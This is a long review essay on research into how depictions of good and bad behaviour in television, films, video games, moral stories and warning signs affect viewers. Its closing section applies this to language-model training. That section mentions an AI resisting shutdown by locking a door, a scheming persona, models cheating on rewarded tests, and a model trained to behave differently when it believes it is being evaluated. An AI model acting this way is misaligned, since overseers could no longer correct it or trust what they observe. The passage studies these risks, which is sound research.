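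The quality of the aggression measures made a much larger difference. Some researchers use a fixed questionnaire with a set scoring method. Others use tasks such as the noise-blast game, where they can score loudness or duration, for the first blast or averaged over all blasts, and may choose whichever score gives a clear result. Drummond and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.026 in studies with a standardised measure and 0.113 in studies without one. Imprecision alone would usually weaken a correlation, so they suspect that flexible scoring inflated the larger figure.

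They also gave each study a point for each of six good practices it followed, such as using independent ratings of how violent a game is. The ten studies with three or more points had an average correlation of 0.012, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Studies with longer gaps between measurements had slightly smaller effects, contrary to the idea that the harm accumulates.

Ferguson, however, was a party to the dispute that this analysis was meant to help resolve. One of the six practices was preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before they see the results, and he was an author of both preregistered studies in the sample. The team had preregistered its main analysis, but its comparison of the ten best studies with the rest was exploratory. Studies that followed good practice may also have differed from the others in other ways, such as who ran them and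 which children took part.

Publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more readily than others, affects the experiments more than the longitudinal studies. Neither Prescott and colleagues nor Drummond and colleagues found signs of it in the longitudinal work. But in 2017 Joseph Hilgard and colleagues reanalysed the experiments from the 2010 meta-analysis and concluded that the meta-analysis had overstated the evidence for short-term effects on behaviour.

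In *Finding Common Ground in Meta-Analysis “Wars” on Violent Video Games* (2019), Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele tried to reconcile the rival analyses. They argued that researchers had focused too much on each analysis's average effect and its statistical significance. Because true effects may differ between settings, they estimated how those effects were distributed. Analysed this way, all the meta-analyses supported the same conclusion, that violent games increase aggression in the vast majority of settings, but almost always by a small amount.

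In *Divergent meta-analyses do not present uniform evidence that violent video game content...*, Aaron Drummond and James Sauer objected that the reconciliation treated all the analyses as equally rigorous and assumed that even tiny effects were real. They wrote that the 2010 evidence, once corrected for publication bias, shows only tiny effects, close to Ferguson's. They also pointed out that pooled studies of extrasensory perception show small, statistically significant effects, although few scientists believe it exists.

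Mathur replied that their correction did not properly allow for variation between studies. A method that allowed for it gave a corrected average of 0.14 for the 2010 analysis, with about 76 per cent of true effects above 0.10 and 10 per cent above 0.20. She added that extrasensory perception is a poor comparison because it was far less plausible to begin with. That is fair, but flawed methods can still produce a small positive average when the true effect is zero, so such an average is weak evidence by itself.

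### Preregistered studies and the latest exchange

Preregistration limits researchers' freedom to choose whichever analysis favours their hypothesis. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the result. Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein used this format in 2019 for *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, whose title states their finding. Drummond and colleagues counted perhaps ten to twelve preregistered studies of violent games by 2020, most of which had found no effect.

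In *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018) had adults play the violent *Grand Theft Auto V*, the non-violent *The Sims 3* or no game for two months. They found no significant changes on a large battery of tests, including measures of aggression and empathy.

Tobias Greitemeyer, who believes the effect is real, argues in *The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression* (2019) that some studies will miss it because it is typically not large. A study needs about 780 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10, and about 2,200 to detect one of 0.06. A single null result from a smaller sample is therefore weak evidence against the effect, though a majority of null results among preregistered studies is harder to dismiss.

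The argument continued in 2026 over data from Czech adolescents followed for two years from about age 11. The original team had found little evidence of harm. Zhaojun Teng and Brad Bushman reanalysed the data and disputed that finding, and Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2026) replied in June in *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research*. Much of the exchange concerned how to score a child's exposure to violence. A child who plays two very violent games and one gentle one can have a lower average score than a child who plays a single fairly violent game, but a higher maximum and total.

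Lacko and colleagues tried several scores. Some results changed, but none of the scores consistently supported the theory that violent games make players more aggressive. They also complained that the theory's supporters could explain almost any result. Supporters could treat a finding that games predict more aggression as confirmation, and explain a finding of no change by saying the harm happened before the study began. Until they specify how large an effect should be and when it should appear, further null results are unlikely to persuade them.

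The longitudinal evidence suggests a correlation between zero and 0.1. At 0.06, the binomial display puts 53 per cent of heavy players and 47 per cent of light players in the more aggressive half. This correlation is much smaller than the one Paik and Comstock found for television, but most of the gap may come from their reliance on experiments and on older studies with weaker safeguards. The gap therefore does not establish that games have less influence than films.

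### Prosocial television and games

The evidence on prosocial television is older and thinner. The overall *d* of 0.28 that Mares found conceals large differences between kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour measured | Prosocial content against neutral or no content (*d*) | Prosocial against antisocial content (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism (sharing, donating, helping, comforting) | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Friendly interaction | 0.27 | 0.30 |
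| Self-control | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Less stereotyped attitudes | 0.29 | too few studies |

The first column of results also includes surveys that compared heavy and light viewers of prosocial programmes. The average effect was largest in children aged six to ten (0.43) and smallest in those aged eleven or over (0.22). Films that researchers made for the purpose had a larger effect (0.50) than real programmes (0.31).

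Mares and Emory Woodard published an updated analysis in 2005. According to Igartua Perosanz, it covered 34 studies with 5,473 children and found an average *r* of 0.23. The figure was again highest for altruism (0.37), followed by friendly interaction (0.24), reduced stereotyping (0.20) and reduced aggression (0.16). Researchers have since pooled 72 studies of prosocial media in general, including games, and linked it to more helping, more empathic concern and less aggression. The link was stronger for helping than for donating or volunteering.

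Prosocial effects are smaller outside the laboratory, as violent ones are. *Social Goals and the Media*, an encyclopedia article, describes a Dutch study in which Wiegman, Kuttschreuter and Baarda followed 466 children for three years. They found no relationship between watching prosocial programmes and being kind, apart from a very slight negative one. The children who saw the most kindness on television also saw the most violence, because they watched the most television. The article reports that most surveys find very weak prosocial effects once researchers control for background factors such as sex and parenting.

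Some viewers react against the message. In a study by Suzanne Pingree, commercials with women in non-traditional roles made most children's views less stereotyped but made eighth-grade boys' views more stereotyped. Such reactions don't show up in an average over all viewers.

Critics have examined studies of prosocial media less closely than those on violent games. All 34 studies in the 2005 analysis date from 1969 to 1989, long before psychologists began to preregister their work. If flexible measures and unpublished null results inflated the estimates for violent media, they could also have inflated those for prosocial media.

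### Which effect is larger

Reviewers disagree about whether prosocial or antisocial depictions have the larger effect. Susan Hearold's 1986 meta-analysis, which drew on more than 105,000 participants, found an average *d* of 0.63 for prosocial effects and 0.31 for antisocial ones. Mares compared her own estimate of 0.28 for prosocial depictions with Paik and Comstock's 0.65 for violent ones and concluded that violent depictions are more powerful. *Social Goals and the Media* later called the two effects reasonably close in size.

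The table below puts the main averages on one scale, with each *d* converted to *r*.

| Analysis | Year | Content | Approximate *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearold | 1986 | Prosocial television | 0.30 |
| Hearold | 1986 | Antisocial television | 0.15 |
| Paik and Comstock | 1994 | Violent television and film | 0.31 |
| Mares | 1996 | Prosocial television, against neutral or no content | 0.14 |
| Mares and Woodard | 2005 | Prosocial television | 0.23 |
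| Ferguson | 2015 | Video games and aggression | 0.06 |
| Prescott and colleagues | 2018 | Violent games and later aggression | 0.08 to 0.11 |
| Drummond and colleagues | 2020 | Violent games and later aggression | 0.06 |

Some pairs of rows support one side and some support the other, so no single pair is a reliable basis for a conclusion. The analyses differ in their share of experiments, the behaviour measured, the viewers' ages and the strictness of the controls. Comparing studies of the same type removes much of the difference in results. Igartua Perosanz gives an average *r* of 0.37 for experiments on violent television and 0.31 for experiments on prosocial television. For surveys, both averages are 0.19. Even this comparison somewhat favours prosocial content, because Mares and Woodard included experiments in which the comparison group watched antisocial content, which widens the gap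 between groups.

Hearold had the advantage of applying the same rules to both kinds of content. But her prosocial outcomes included buying books, imagination and safety activism, which are probably easier to change than kindness. Makers of prosocial programmes also often design them to teach a lesson, while most makers of violent films want to entertain. Her larger figure for prosocial content may partly measure the difference between teaching and entertainment.

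Experiments that show both kinds of content to similar people avoid most of these problems. In 1973 Friedrich and Stein showed four-year-olds *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood*, aggressive cartoons or neutral films for four weeks and observed their play. According to Mares, the children who saw *Mister Rogers* became more persistent and more obedient to rules. They were no better than the neutral group at tolerating delay, but the children who saw the cartoons were significantly worse. *Mister Rogers* therefore had more influence than the cartoons on persistence and obedience to rules, but less on tolerance of delay.

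Greitemeyer and Silvia Osswald tested whether video games affect helping. Their participants spent eight minutes playing *Lemmings*, the rescue game from Li and colleagues' study, a violent game called *Lamers*, or *Tetris*. The experimenter then spilled some pens. Tear and Nielsen (2013) report in *Failure to Demonstrate That Playing Violent Video Games Diminishes Prosocial Behavior* that 67 per cent of the *Lemmings* players in that study helped to pick them up, against 33 per cent of the *Tetris* players and 28 per cent of the *Lamers* players. Compared with *Tetris*, the prosocial game raised the log-odds of helping by 1.42 and the violent game lowered them by 0.24. At face value, this is one of the clearest results in favour of good depictions being more formative than bad ones.

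Tear and Nielsen could not replicate this result. In their first experiment, 64 students played one of four modern games for 20 minutes. Three of the 16 who looked after animals in *World of Zoo* helped with the pens, compared with five of the 16 who played a non-violent puzzle game, six who shot zombies in *Call of Duty* and two who played *Grand Theft Auto*. None of these differences was statistically significant.

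That experiment was a weak test of the original claim. With 16 people in each group, it had at best an even chance of detecting a difference as large as the original one. Students also found the zoo game less exciting than the others, and they filled in questionnaires for five to ten minutes before the pens fell, so any brief effect could have faded. A second experiment shortened the delay but left out the prosocial game. Tear and Nielsen used classic games again in a third experiment and still found no effect. The original effect may be real, but the estimate of its size is unreliable.

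Greitemeyer and Dirk Mügge made a broader comparison in *Video games do affect social outcomes* (2014), which pooled 98 studies with 36,965 participants. Violent games were associated with more aggression and less helping, and prosocial games with less aggression and more helping. The pattern held in experiments, surveys and longitudinal studies. Because the paper analysed both kinds of game together, it is better evidence that both have an effect than a comparison of separate reviews. However, the results for each kind of game still came from different studies, with different participants and tests.

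In much of this evidence, content tends to have the most effect on the behaviour it shows. In Mares and Woodard's analysis, prosocial television correlated more strongly with altruism (0.37) than with reduced aggression (0.16). *Lamers* barely affected helping, even in the study where *Lemmings* apparently doubled it. Mares's figures for altruism also fit this pattern, because prosocial content had about the same advantage over antisocial content as over neutral content. If violent films had made children much less generous, the advantage over antisocial content should have been larger.

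Researchers will therefore tend to find that good depictions matter more if they measure helping, and that bad depictions matter more if they measure aggression. This choice of outcome may explain much of the disagreement over which kind has the stronger effect. The human evidence suggests that the two effects are broadly similar in size, with neither reliably larger overall.

### How far the effects spread

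If content mainly affects the behaviour it shows, effects should be larger when the test closely matches the depiction. Mares's correlation of 0.33 between similarity and effect size supports this, although similarity accounted for only about 11 per cent of the variation between results. Some of the most striking experiments involved a very close match. In one from 1975, children saw an episode of *Lassie* in which a boy risks his life to save a puppy. They then played a game for points while listening to puppies in a distant kennel. If the puppies seemed distressed, the children could press a button to call for help, but doing so reduced their score. Those who had seen the rescue pressed the button for nearly twice as long as those who had seen an ordinary episode.

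Bad behaviour is also most strongly correlated with media that shows the same kind of behaviour. Martins and Weaver (2019) pooled 33 studies, with nearly 21,000 participants, of relational aggression, which means harming someone through their relationships, for instance by spreading lies about them. Exposure to media that showed relational aggression had a correlation of 0.21 with such behaviour or thoughts about it. The correlation was 0.15 for media that showed physical aggression and 0.08 for media with no specific type of content.

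Physical violence on screen was thus about 70 per cent as strongly linked to viewers' relational aggression as on-screen relational aggression was. A viewer might learn from a fight scene that hurting people is acceptable, and then hurt someone through gossip. This would fit Hearold's conclusion that antisocial behaviour generalises more readily than prosocial behaviour. The support is only indirect, because Martins and Weaver did not study prosocial content and many of the links may reflect what aggressive people choose to watch.

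Hearold's finding may also have a simpler explanation, which is that researchers define aggression broadly. A researcher who shows a film of a fistfight can count insults, shoves and noise blasts as aggression, whereas prosocial studies often use narrower measures, such as the number of tokens given to charity. A broader measure will detect more spread even if viewers generalise equally from both kinds of depiction. To settle the question, researchers would need to test both kinds on acts that are equally different from what the viewers saw.

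### Evidence from ordinary life

Classroom studies suggest that watching kind behaviour on television has little effect on children without help from an adult. Friedrich-Cofer and colleagues showed 20 episodes of *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood* over eight weeks to children in Head Start, an American preschool programme for poor families. The episodes alone changed little. Adding related books and toys increased friendly contact but also aggression, probably because the children became more active overall. Only children who also practised the behaviour in role play, and learned words to describe it, became friendlier without becoming more aggressive. Jerome and Dorothy Singer found similar results with *Barney & Friends*.

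The evaluation of *Freestyle*, the series against gender stereotypes, found the same pattern on a larger scale, with more than 7,000 children. Children changed most when they watched in class and discussed the programmes with a teacher, and least when they watched at home. The large effects of prosocial films in the laboratory are therefore a poor guide to what a broadcaster can achieve by airing kinder programmes.

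In *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* (2009), the economists Gordon Dahl and Stefano DellaVigna compared American cinema audiences with same-day assaults from 1995 to 2004. Violent crime fell on days when more people went to violent films. For each extra million viewers, it fell by 1.1 to 1.3 per cent between six in the evening and midnight, and by more after midnight.

Dahl and DellaVigna attribute their result to violent films drawing in people who are prone to violence and keeping them away from places where they might drink and fight. This does not contradict the laboratory experiments, because those compare a violent film with another film, while Dahl and DellaVigna compare an evening at a violent film with whatever the audience would otherwise have done. Their study also covers only the hours around each showing, so it does not show whether years of watching violent films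 make people more aggressive.

News coverage of suicide is one of the few areas in which researchers have studied both harmful and helpful depictions of the same problem. In a 2010 paper, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues examined Austrian newspaper reports from 2005. Repeated reporting of suicides was associated with higher suicide rates afterwards, while stories about people who had considered suicide but coped with the crisis were associated with lower rates. The data were observational, so other events could have influenced both the coverage and the rates.

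Later reviews give firmer figures for both harmful and protective stories. In 2020 Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues pooled studies of celebrity suicide coverage and found that suicides rose by about 13 per cent in the following weeks. They found no clear increase after general reporting on suicide. In a 2022 review of randomised trials, stories of hope and recovery reduced suicidal thoughts among vulnerable people, with a *d* of about 0.22. These figures cannot show which kind of story has more influence, because one measures deaths across a population and the other measures suicidal thoughts reported soon after reading or watching a story.

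## Stories that show bad behaviour and then correct it

A news story about someone who came through a suicidal crisis describes both the danger and a way out of it. Fiction also mixes good and bad behaviour, because most plots need something to go wrong. According to Mares, Liss and Reinhardt compared cartoons with a clear moral to ordinary cartoons in 1980 and found similar amounts of aggression in both. A broadcaster who adds programmes with a good message may therefore be showing more bad behaviour as well.

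In some mixed stories, a character does wrong and suffers for it, like the punished attacker in Bandura's film. In others, the wrongdoer regrets the act and confesses or makes amends. In stories about resisting temptation, the character wants to break a rule but obeys it. Superhero stories often present the hero's violence as justified because it serves a good cause.

Stories in which a character resists temptation have had the most consistent effects. Besides the forbidden-toy experiment, Mares describes a 1972 study in which Stein and Bryan used a film to teach girls aged about eight to ten a bowling game. The player in the film took either only the nickels she had earned or more than she had earned. Girls who saw the honest player followed the rules more closely. But stories of resisted temptation contain no bad act to correct, and stories that do contain one have had much less reliable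 effects.

### Conflicts that end well

In 1976 Silverman showed three-year-olds segments of *Sesame Street* in which characters had a conflict and then resolved it. The children became less cooperative. Three years later, Liss and Reinhardt reported that *Superfriends*, a cartoon about a team of superheroes, led to more aggression than either purely antisocial or purely prosocial content. Mares gives the direction of both results but not their size, and notes that only a few researchers had tried to separate these effects.

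The *Superfriends* result is surprising because if the children had ignored the heroes' kindness, they should have been about as aggressive as children who saw only bad behaviour, not more so. Liss and Reinhardt suggested that the heroes' goodness made their violence seem morally justified, which would mean the good content made the bad content more harmful. The superhero cartoon may also have been more exciting. To rule that out, researchers would need to compare two versions of one episode, with heroes throwing the punches in one and villains throwing the same punches in the other.

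Later interviews suggest that some young children admire superheroes for their violence. Neuroscience News' *Superhero Culture Magnifies Aggressive, Not Defending Behaviors* describes a study that asked preschoolers why they liked their favourite hero. Among those who named a characteristic of the hero, 20 per cent mentioned violent skills ("He's big and can punch") and 10 per cent mentioned defending people. The researchers followed 240 children and found that those more engaged with superheroes were more aggressive a year later, but no more likely to defend others. Children who are already aggressive may also be drawn to superheroes.

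Young children often miss the moral. Wilson (2008), in *Media and children's aggression, fear and altruism*, describes a study in which children aged four to ten watched an episode of *Mighty Morphin Power Rangers*. Most agreed that it had a moral, but only the eight- to ten-year-olds could identify it (work comes before play), while the younger ones focused on the fighting. Mares cites research by Collins showing that young children are particularly bad at linking an act to its outcome when commercials come between them, so they may not connect a punishment after the break with the misdeed before it.

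In 2008, Mares and Acosta found a similar problem with an episode of *Clifford the Big Red Dog* that contains no fighting. Some dogs meet a three-legged dog, treat it badly for fear of catching "three-legged dog disease", and eventually learn to accept it. Utne Reader's *Mixed Messages in Children's Television Programming* quotes a child who thought the lesson was "not to get sick, not to get germs". *Moral Comprehension of Picture Books* (Bos, 2021) reports that many children gave plot details as the lesson, and that the episode did not teach them that they could be friends with disabled children.

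Cingel, Snyder and colleagues (2024), in *Making the moral of the story stick*, argue that the structure of such episodes is partly to blame. Many programmes show antisocial behaviour for the first three-quarters and good behaviour only at the end, and children tend to focus on what they see most. UC Davis, Cingel's university, gives the example of a 12-minute story that spends nine minutes on the problem or exclusion and at most three on the solution. Cingel and colleagues report that in several studies, children became more likely to exclude others after watching an episode that promoted inclusion.

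The same team found that a 30-second clip explaining the message before the episode increased prosocial behaviour and reduced stigmatising attitudes. (Developers sometimes label bad examples in a language model's training text for a similar reason.) The clip hardly changed how much time went to the problem and how much to the solution, so its success suggests that misunderstanding matters more than how the minutes are divided. The benefit may not be dependable, though. Mares, Cingel and colleagues tested other episodes between 2010 and 2022, often with extra help for viewers, and generally found no change in behaviour.

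Producers can catch some of these failures before broadcast. The makers of *Sesame Street* test episodes on preschoolers, and in 1992 they scrapped one about divorce because the children misunderstood it. They did not return to the subject until 2012. Cingel and colleagues also describe a successful episode of *Arthur*, in which a main character experiences life as a character with Asperger's syndrome does. After one viewing, children were better at taking another person's perspective. The episode gave them a concrete example of understanding someone, so they did not have to infer the lesson from a quarrel.

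### Rewarded honesty and punished lying

*Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?* (Lee, Talwar and colleagues, 2014) tested a story in which honesty is rewarded against stories in which lying is punished. The researchers asked 268 Canadian children aged three to seven to identify hidden toys by their sounds. An experimenter then put out a toy whose sound gave no clue, told the child not to peek and left the room for a minute. Hidden cameras showed that 198 children peeked. The experimenter came back, covered the toy, read the child a story and asked whether the child had peeked.

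Each child heard one of four stories. In *Pinocchio*, the puppet's nose grows when he lies. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, a wolf eats a boy whom nobody believes any more. In *George Washington and the Cherry Tree*, George admits to cutting down the tree and his father praises his honesty. The control group heard *The Tortoise and the Hare*, which is not about lying.

Lee and colleagues had expected all three honesty stories to work, but only *George Washington* did. Among children who had peeked, the odds of confessing were 3.13 times as high after that story as after the control story (95 per cent confidence interval 1.42 to 6.92), which is equivalent to a *d* of roughly 0.6. Lee and colleagues also describe these children as "more than three times less likely to lie", but this confuses odds with probabilities. Elsewhere they report that the story reduced lying by about 18 per cent and call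 the effect modest.

In a second experiment, 60 other children heard a version in which George denies cutting down the tree. When his father finds out, he takes away George's axe and says he is very disappointed. These children did not confess significantly more often than the control group. Lee and colleagues concluded that praising honesty may work better than stressing the harm of lying.

When Lee and colleagues changed the ending, they replaced praise with punishment and also replaced a boy who confesses with a boy who lies. The original story may have worked because George received praise, or because it gave children who had just broken a rule an example of someone confessing. A version in which George confesses and his father says nothing would help to separate these explanations. Lee and colleagues also compared the reversed story with the control story rather than directly with the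 original. Two stories may not differ significantly from each other even when only one of them differs significantly from the control.

The instructions complicate the result further. Before asking about the toy, the experimenter told children to be like George Washington, or not to be like Pinocchio or the boy who cried wolf. According to the paper, the second experiment changed only the story. If the instruction stayed the same, the experimenter was asking children to be like a boy who had just lied. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the story without the instruction, or whether any effect lasts.

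Bandura's finding that children copied an attacker less after seeing him punished doesn't necessarily conflict with this result, because the children faced different tasks. Children in Bandura's experiment could respond to the punishment by simply not copying the attacker. A child who had peeked in Lee and colleagues' experiment had to admit it, which is unpleasant, and the stories about punished liars helped less with that.

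### Warnings that make bad behaviour look common

Public warnings often describe bad behaviour to condemn it. Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006), in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, argued that such warnings can backfire because people also learn from them how common the behaviour is. They distinguished descriptive norms (what people usually do) from injunctive norms (what people approve or disapprove of), and tested the distinction at Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona, where visitors were taking fossilised wood.

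The researchers laid out 20 pieces of wood at a time along each of three paths, put a sign at the entrance and counted the missing pieces after two hours. Over five weekends, 2,655 visitors took part. The table gives the number of missing pieces, calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Message on the sign | Picture | Pieces taken |
|---|---|---|
| Please don't remove the wood | One thief, with a red bar across his hand | 5 of 300 (1.67%) |
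| Please leave the wood | A visitor admiring and photographing wood | 16 of 300 (5.33%) |
| Many past visitors have removed wood | Three visitors taking wood | 19 of 240 (7.92%) |
| The vast majority have left the wood | Three visitors admiring and photographing wood | 15 of 300 (5.00%) |

The most and least effective signs both showed theft, but the most effective presented it as one person's forbidden act and the least effective as something many visitors did. Depicting bad behaviour therefore does not by itself explain the damage. The least effective sign resembled the park's own, which warned that visitors stole 14 tons of wood a year. Park officials kept their sign after Cialdini and colleagues reported their results, because visitors had told rangers that such information would make them less likely to steal.

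Only 55 pieces were missing in total. The difference between the two signs about past visitors was not statistically significant. The tests also treated each piece as an independent chance of theft, although one visitor could have taken several.

The 2006 paper reports no condition without a sign, so its results show only that some warnings work better than others. Popular accounts nevertheless describe the sign about past thefts as worse than no sign. Isegoria's *Everybody Else is Stealing Petrified Wood* (2009), a blog post, quotes a version in which visitors took 2.92 per cent of the pieces when there was no sign and the warning almost tripled theft. A caption in a Macmillan textbook makes the same comparison.

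A similar experiment did include a comparison with no added sign. *The impact of normative message types on off-trail hiking* (Winter, 2006) tested four messages asking visitors to stay on the trails among giant sequoias. The message that many past visitors had left the trails was again the least effective. But Land and Water Partnership's *Effective Wording on Signs* gives off-trail rates of 18.7 per cent with that message, 30.9 per cent with no added sign and 5 per cent with the best sign. Even the least effective message therefore seems to have worked much better than no added sign.

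Cialdini and colleagues also list programmes that seem to have done harm. Participants in a university programme had more symptoms of eating disorders after young women described their own disorders to them. New Jersey teenagers were more likely to see suicide as a possible solution to their problems after a programme told them how many young people kill themselves. School pupils who practised refusing drinks from classmates came to believe that drinking was more common among their peers. The pupils had rehearsed the right response, but the exercise also implied that classmates would often offer them drinks.

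Displays of regret can have a similar effect. Petrified Forest once had a "wall of shame" with letters from visitors who had mailed back stolen wood. Smithsonian magazine's *Protecting Arizona's Petrified Forest Can Be as Easy as Taking a Hike* reports that the park later removed most of the letters, partly because some visitors had taken wood just to return it and have their letters displayed.

People can also accept a warning and decide it does not apply to them. *Reducing and understanding petrified wood theft at Petrified Forest National Park* (1998) describes interviews in which most thieves said their piece was too small to matter. They thought the message was about larger pieces and did not consider taking a chip to be stealing. Even so, a sign in that study reduced the theft rate from 2.1 to about 1.4 per cent.

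### How discussion changes the effect

An adult who watches with a child can supply the connection or judgement that the story leaves unclear. Wilson describes an experiment in which researchers encouraged some primary-school children to think about the victim while watching a violent cartoon. These children liked the attacker less and thought the violence less justified than the other children did. The boys who received this guidance were also less aggressive afterwards, but it did not change the behaviour of the girls, who were less aggressive to begin with.

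In the Head Start study by Friedrich-Cofer and colleagues, *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood* worked best with role play and other activities, which supports the value of adult involvement. But Friedrich explains in *The Effects of Prosocial Television and Environmental Conditions on Preschool Children* that the researchers assigned 13 whole classes, rather than individual children, to four treatments. Each treatment had only about three classes, so a few good teachers could have influenced the result. The programme improved social behaviour most in loosely organised classes with warm teachers.

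The *Freestyle* evaluation was much larger and also found the strongest effects when teachers added activities. But those children spent more time on the subject, so the benefit may not have come from discussion itself. The children who watched at home had also chosen to watch, so they are hard to compare with children in class.

Some lessons address the appeal of violent heroes directly. Oregon State University describes a programme for 496 children in 32 primary-school classes. It taught them that superheroes' actions are pretend and offered real heroes instead, such as nurses and scientists. The children later reported identifying less with violent superheroes, though they may partly have been repeating what they had been taught.

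Discussing a programme can also worsen behaviour. In 1982 Rubinstein and Sprafkin studied adolescents in a psychiatric institution, most of whom had serious social problems. Some watched two weeks of prosocial programmes such as *Fat Albert and the Cosby Kids*, some also discussed the themes, and others formed a control group. According to Mares, the programmes had positive effects, but the adolescents who discussed them became more aggressive, and those with lower IQs became less altruistic. Rubinstein and Sprafkin suggested that rebellious teenagers rejected the message when an adult openly endorsed it, but accepted it when a story conveyed it.

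### What separates corrections that work from those that fail

A correction is more likely to work when viewers connect the bad act with its outcome. Preschoolers often cannot do this without help, which would explain why the quarrels on *Sesame Street* backfired and why a short explanation before an episode helped. Older viewers understand the connection but may still conclude, for example, that everyone behaves this way or that violence is acceptable when heroes use it. The story therefore also has to avoid making the bad act look common or justified.

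Meeting both conditions may not be enough. The reversed George Washington story clearly links the lie to the punishment, and George's father condemns the lie. Lee and colleagues also asked the children about key plot points to make sure they had followed the story. The story still did not significantly increase confessions, perhaps because nobody in it confesses. Viewers may need to see the better behaviour as well as the consequences of the bad, but the evidence for this comes mainly from one experiment that tested children immediately after the story.

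The evidence on conflicts that end well is weaker still, because the main behavioural results come from a few studies in the 1970s. Even purely good content does not always have the effects that early researchers reported. In *Do cartoons trigger an influence on children's altruism?*, Lulciuc, Minulescu and Maricuțoiu (2020) randomly assigned 140 children, aged about seven on average, to watch prosocial, antisocial or neutral cartoons. The prosocial cartoons did not increase donations.

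## How a language model learns from depictions

Language models learn from depictions more simply than the children in Bandura's experiments did. A story about an AI can influence a model only through the corrections that training makes to the model's next-token predictions.

### What one document changes

Training tries to reduce a quantity called the loss. For a document of *T* tokens, it is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

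Each term in the loss measures how badly the model predicted one token from the tokens before it. A token the model gave a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, one it gave 0.5 adds 0.69, and one it gave 0.1 adds 2.30. After each batch of text, training adjusts the model slightly to reduce the loss.

Suppose an engineer in a story is about to switch off an AI, and the AI can only allow it or lock the door. The model gives a probability of 0.55 to the AI allowing it and 0.45 to the AI locking the door. If the AI allows the shutdown, training raises the log-odds of that continuation roughly in proportion to 0.45, the probability the model had given to the alternative. If the AI locks the door, training lowers those log-odds roughly in proportion to 0.55. Unexpected acts therefore have more effect on the model, and an act it was already almost certain of has almost none.

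The same arithmetic explains why models tend to copy proportions. Suppose 55 of every 100 such stories show the AI allowing the shutdown, and the model gives that outcome a probability of 55 per cent. The pushes towards that outcome total 55 × 0.45 = 24.75, and the pushes away from it total 45 × 0.55 = 24.75. They cancel, so the prediction stays at 55 per cent. If the mix of stories changes, the prediction changes until the pushes cancel again.

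In real training, most tokens in a story have nothing to do with the AI's choice, so a long novel may contain only a few that do. The model also learns different proportions of good and bad behaviour for different contexts. Computers may turn against the crew in much science fiction but follow orders in nearly every instruction manual, and a model has to distinguish the two to predict well. A customer's question about a refund is more like the manual. But the model uses the same internal numbers for all text, so correcting its predictions on a story can also change its predictions elsewhere.

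### From description to conduct

A language model's predictions become behaviour because of how developers use the model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that a base model can already serve as a simple assistant. The developer gives it text laid out as a conversation between a user and an AI assistant, and the model continues with the assistant's next line. If that line is a computer command and other software runs it, the prediction becomes an action.

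For a story about AIs to affect a model's behaviour, the model has to apply what it learned from the story to a conversation in which it writes as an AI. Researchers call this out-of-context learning, because the relevant information is in the training data and not in the prompt (the context). *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. The training text included no examples of these chatbots answering questions. The researchers then put a chatbot's name and a question in the prompt and checked whether the model's response matched the chatbot's description.

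The model mostly failed to act on the chatbot descriptions it was trained on. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, it gave the right kind of response in at most 6 per cent of cases. It had scored 2 per cent before this training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. With 300 different paraphrases instead, it reached 17 per cent. When the prompt gave only an alias, such as the name of the company that made the chatbot, the model had to combine information from two documents, and the best score was 9 per cent. Even the smallest models could learn to recall the descriptions, but larger ones were better at acting on them.

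GPT-3 is a weak model by current standards, and others have since found broader effects. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) summarises work by Treutlein and colleagues, whose models inferred a fact from many documents when no single document was enough to identify it. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model called Llama Nemotron on documents stating that it adds type hints (labels for the kind of data a variable holds) to Python code only during evaluations. The model then added type hints when the prompt stated or implied that it was being evaluated.

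Descriptions can also change what a model learns from later training. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of invented chatbots, then trained it in rounds to behave like one of them. The model took on more of that chatbot's characteristic behaviour than it did without the descriptions.

Berglund and colleagues found a more dramatic case with reinforcement learning. They rewarded a small model for writing positive film reviews, and gave it about ten times as much for answering in German. The prompt named Pangolin but did not mention German. After 500 training steps, models trained on the Pangolin descriptions answered in German 88 per cent of the time, while models trained on the same text without them never discovered the larger reward. Afterwards, the first group tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot.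 The descriptions had led the models to try German, and the reward then made it a general habit. Stories about AIs that cheat on tests could work in the same way if they make a model more likely to try cheating where cheating is rewarded.

### Why researchers talk about characters

A story about an AI that refuses to lie might affect only the model's predictions about lying. Many researchers expect it to do more, because a model that predicts stories well has to keep track of what kind of character is acting. If the model treats "AI" as a clue to the character, the probability of an act is a weighted average:

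$$P(\text{act} \mid \text{AI}) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid \text{AI}) \, P(\text{act} \mid c)$$

Here *c* is a possible character, P(*c* | AI) is the weight the model gives that character when the prompt describes the speaker as an AI, and P(act | *c*) is how likely that character is to perform the act.

Suppose there are two characters. A loyal assistant has a weight of 0.8 and does harm in 5 per cent of risky situations, while a schemer has a weight of 0.2 and does harm in 75 per cent. Together they give a harm rate of 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.75, or 19 per cent. If new stories raise the loyal assistant's weight to 0.9 and lower the schemer's to 0.1, the rate falls to 12 per cent. Because the weights apply to everything the characters do, the formula also predicts that stories about honesty could change how the model responds to a shutdown.

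Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for the mix of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws on when it is prompted to play a role such as AI assistant. The alignment prior is the left-hand side of the formula before post-training begins.

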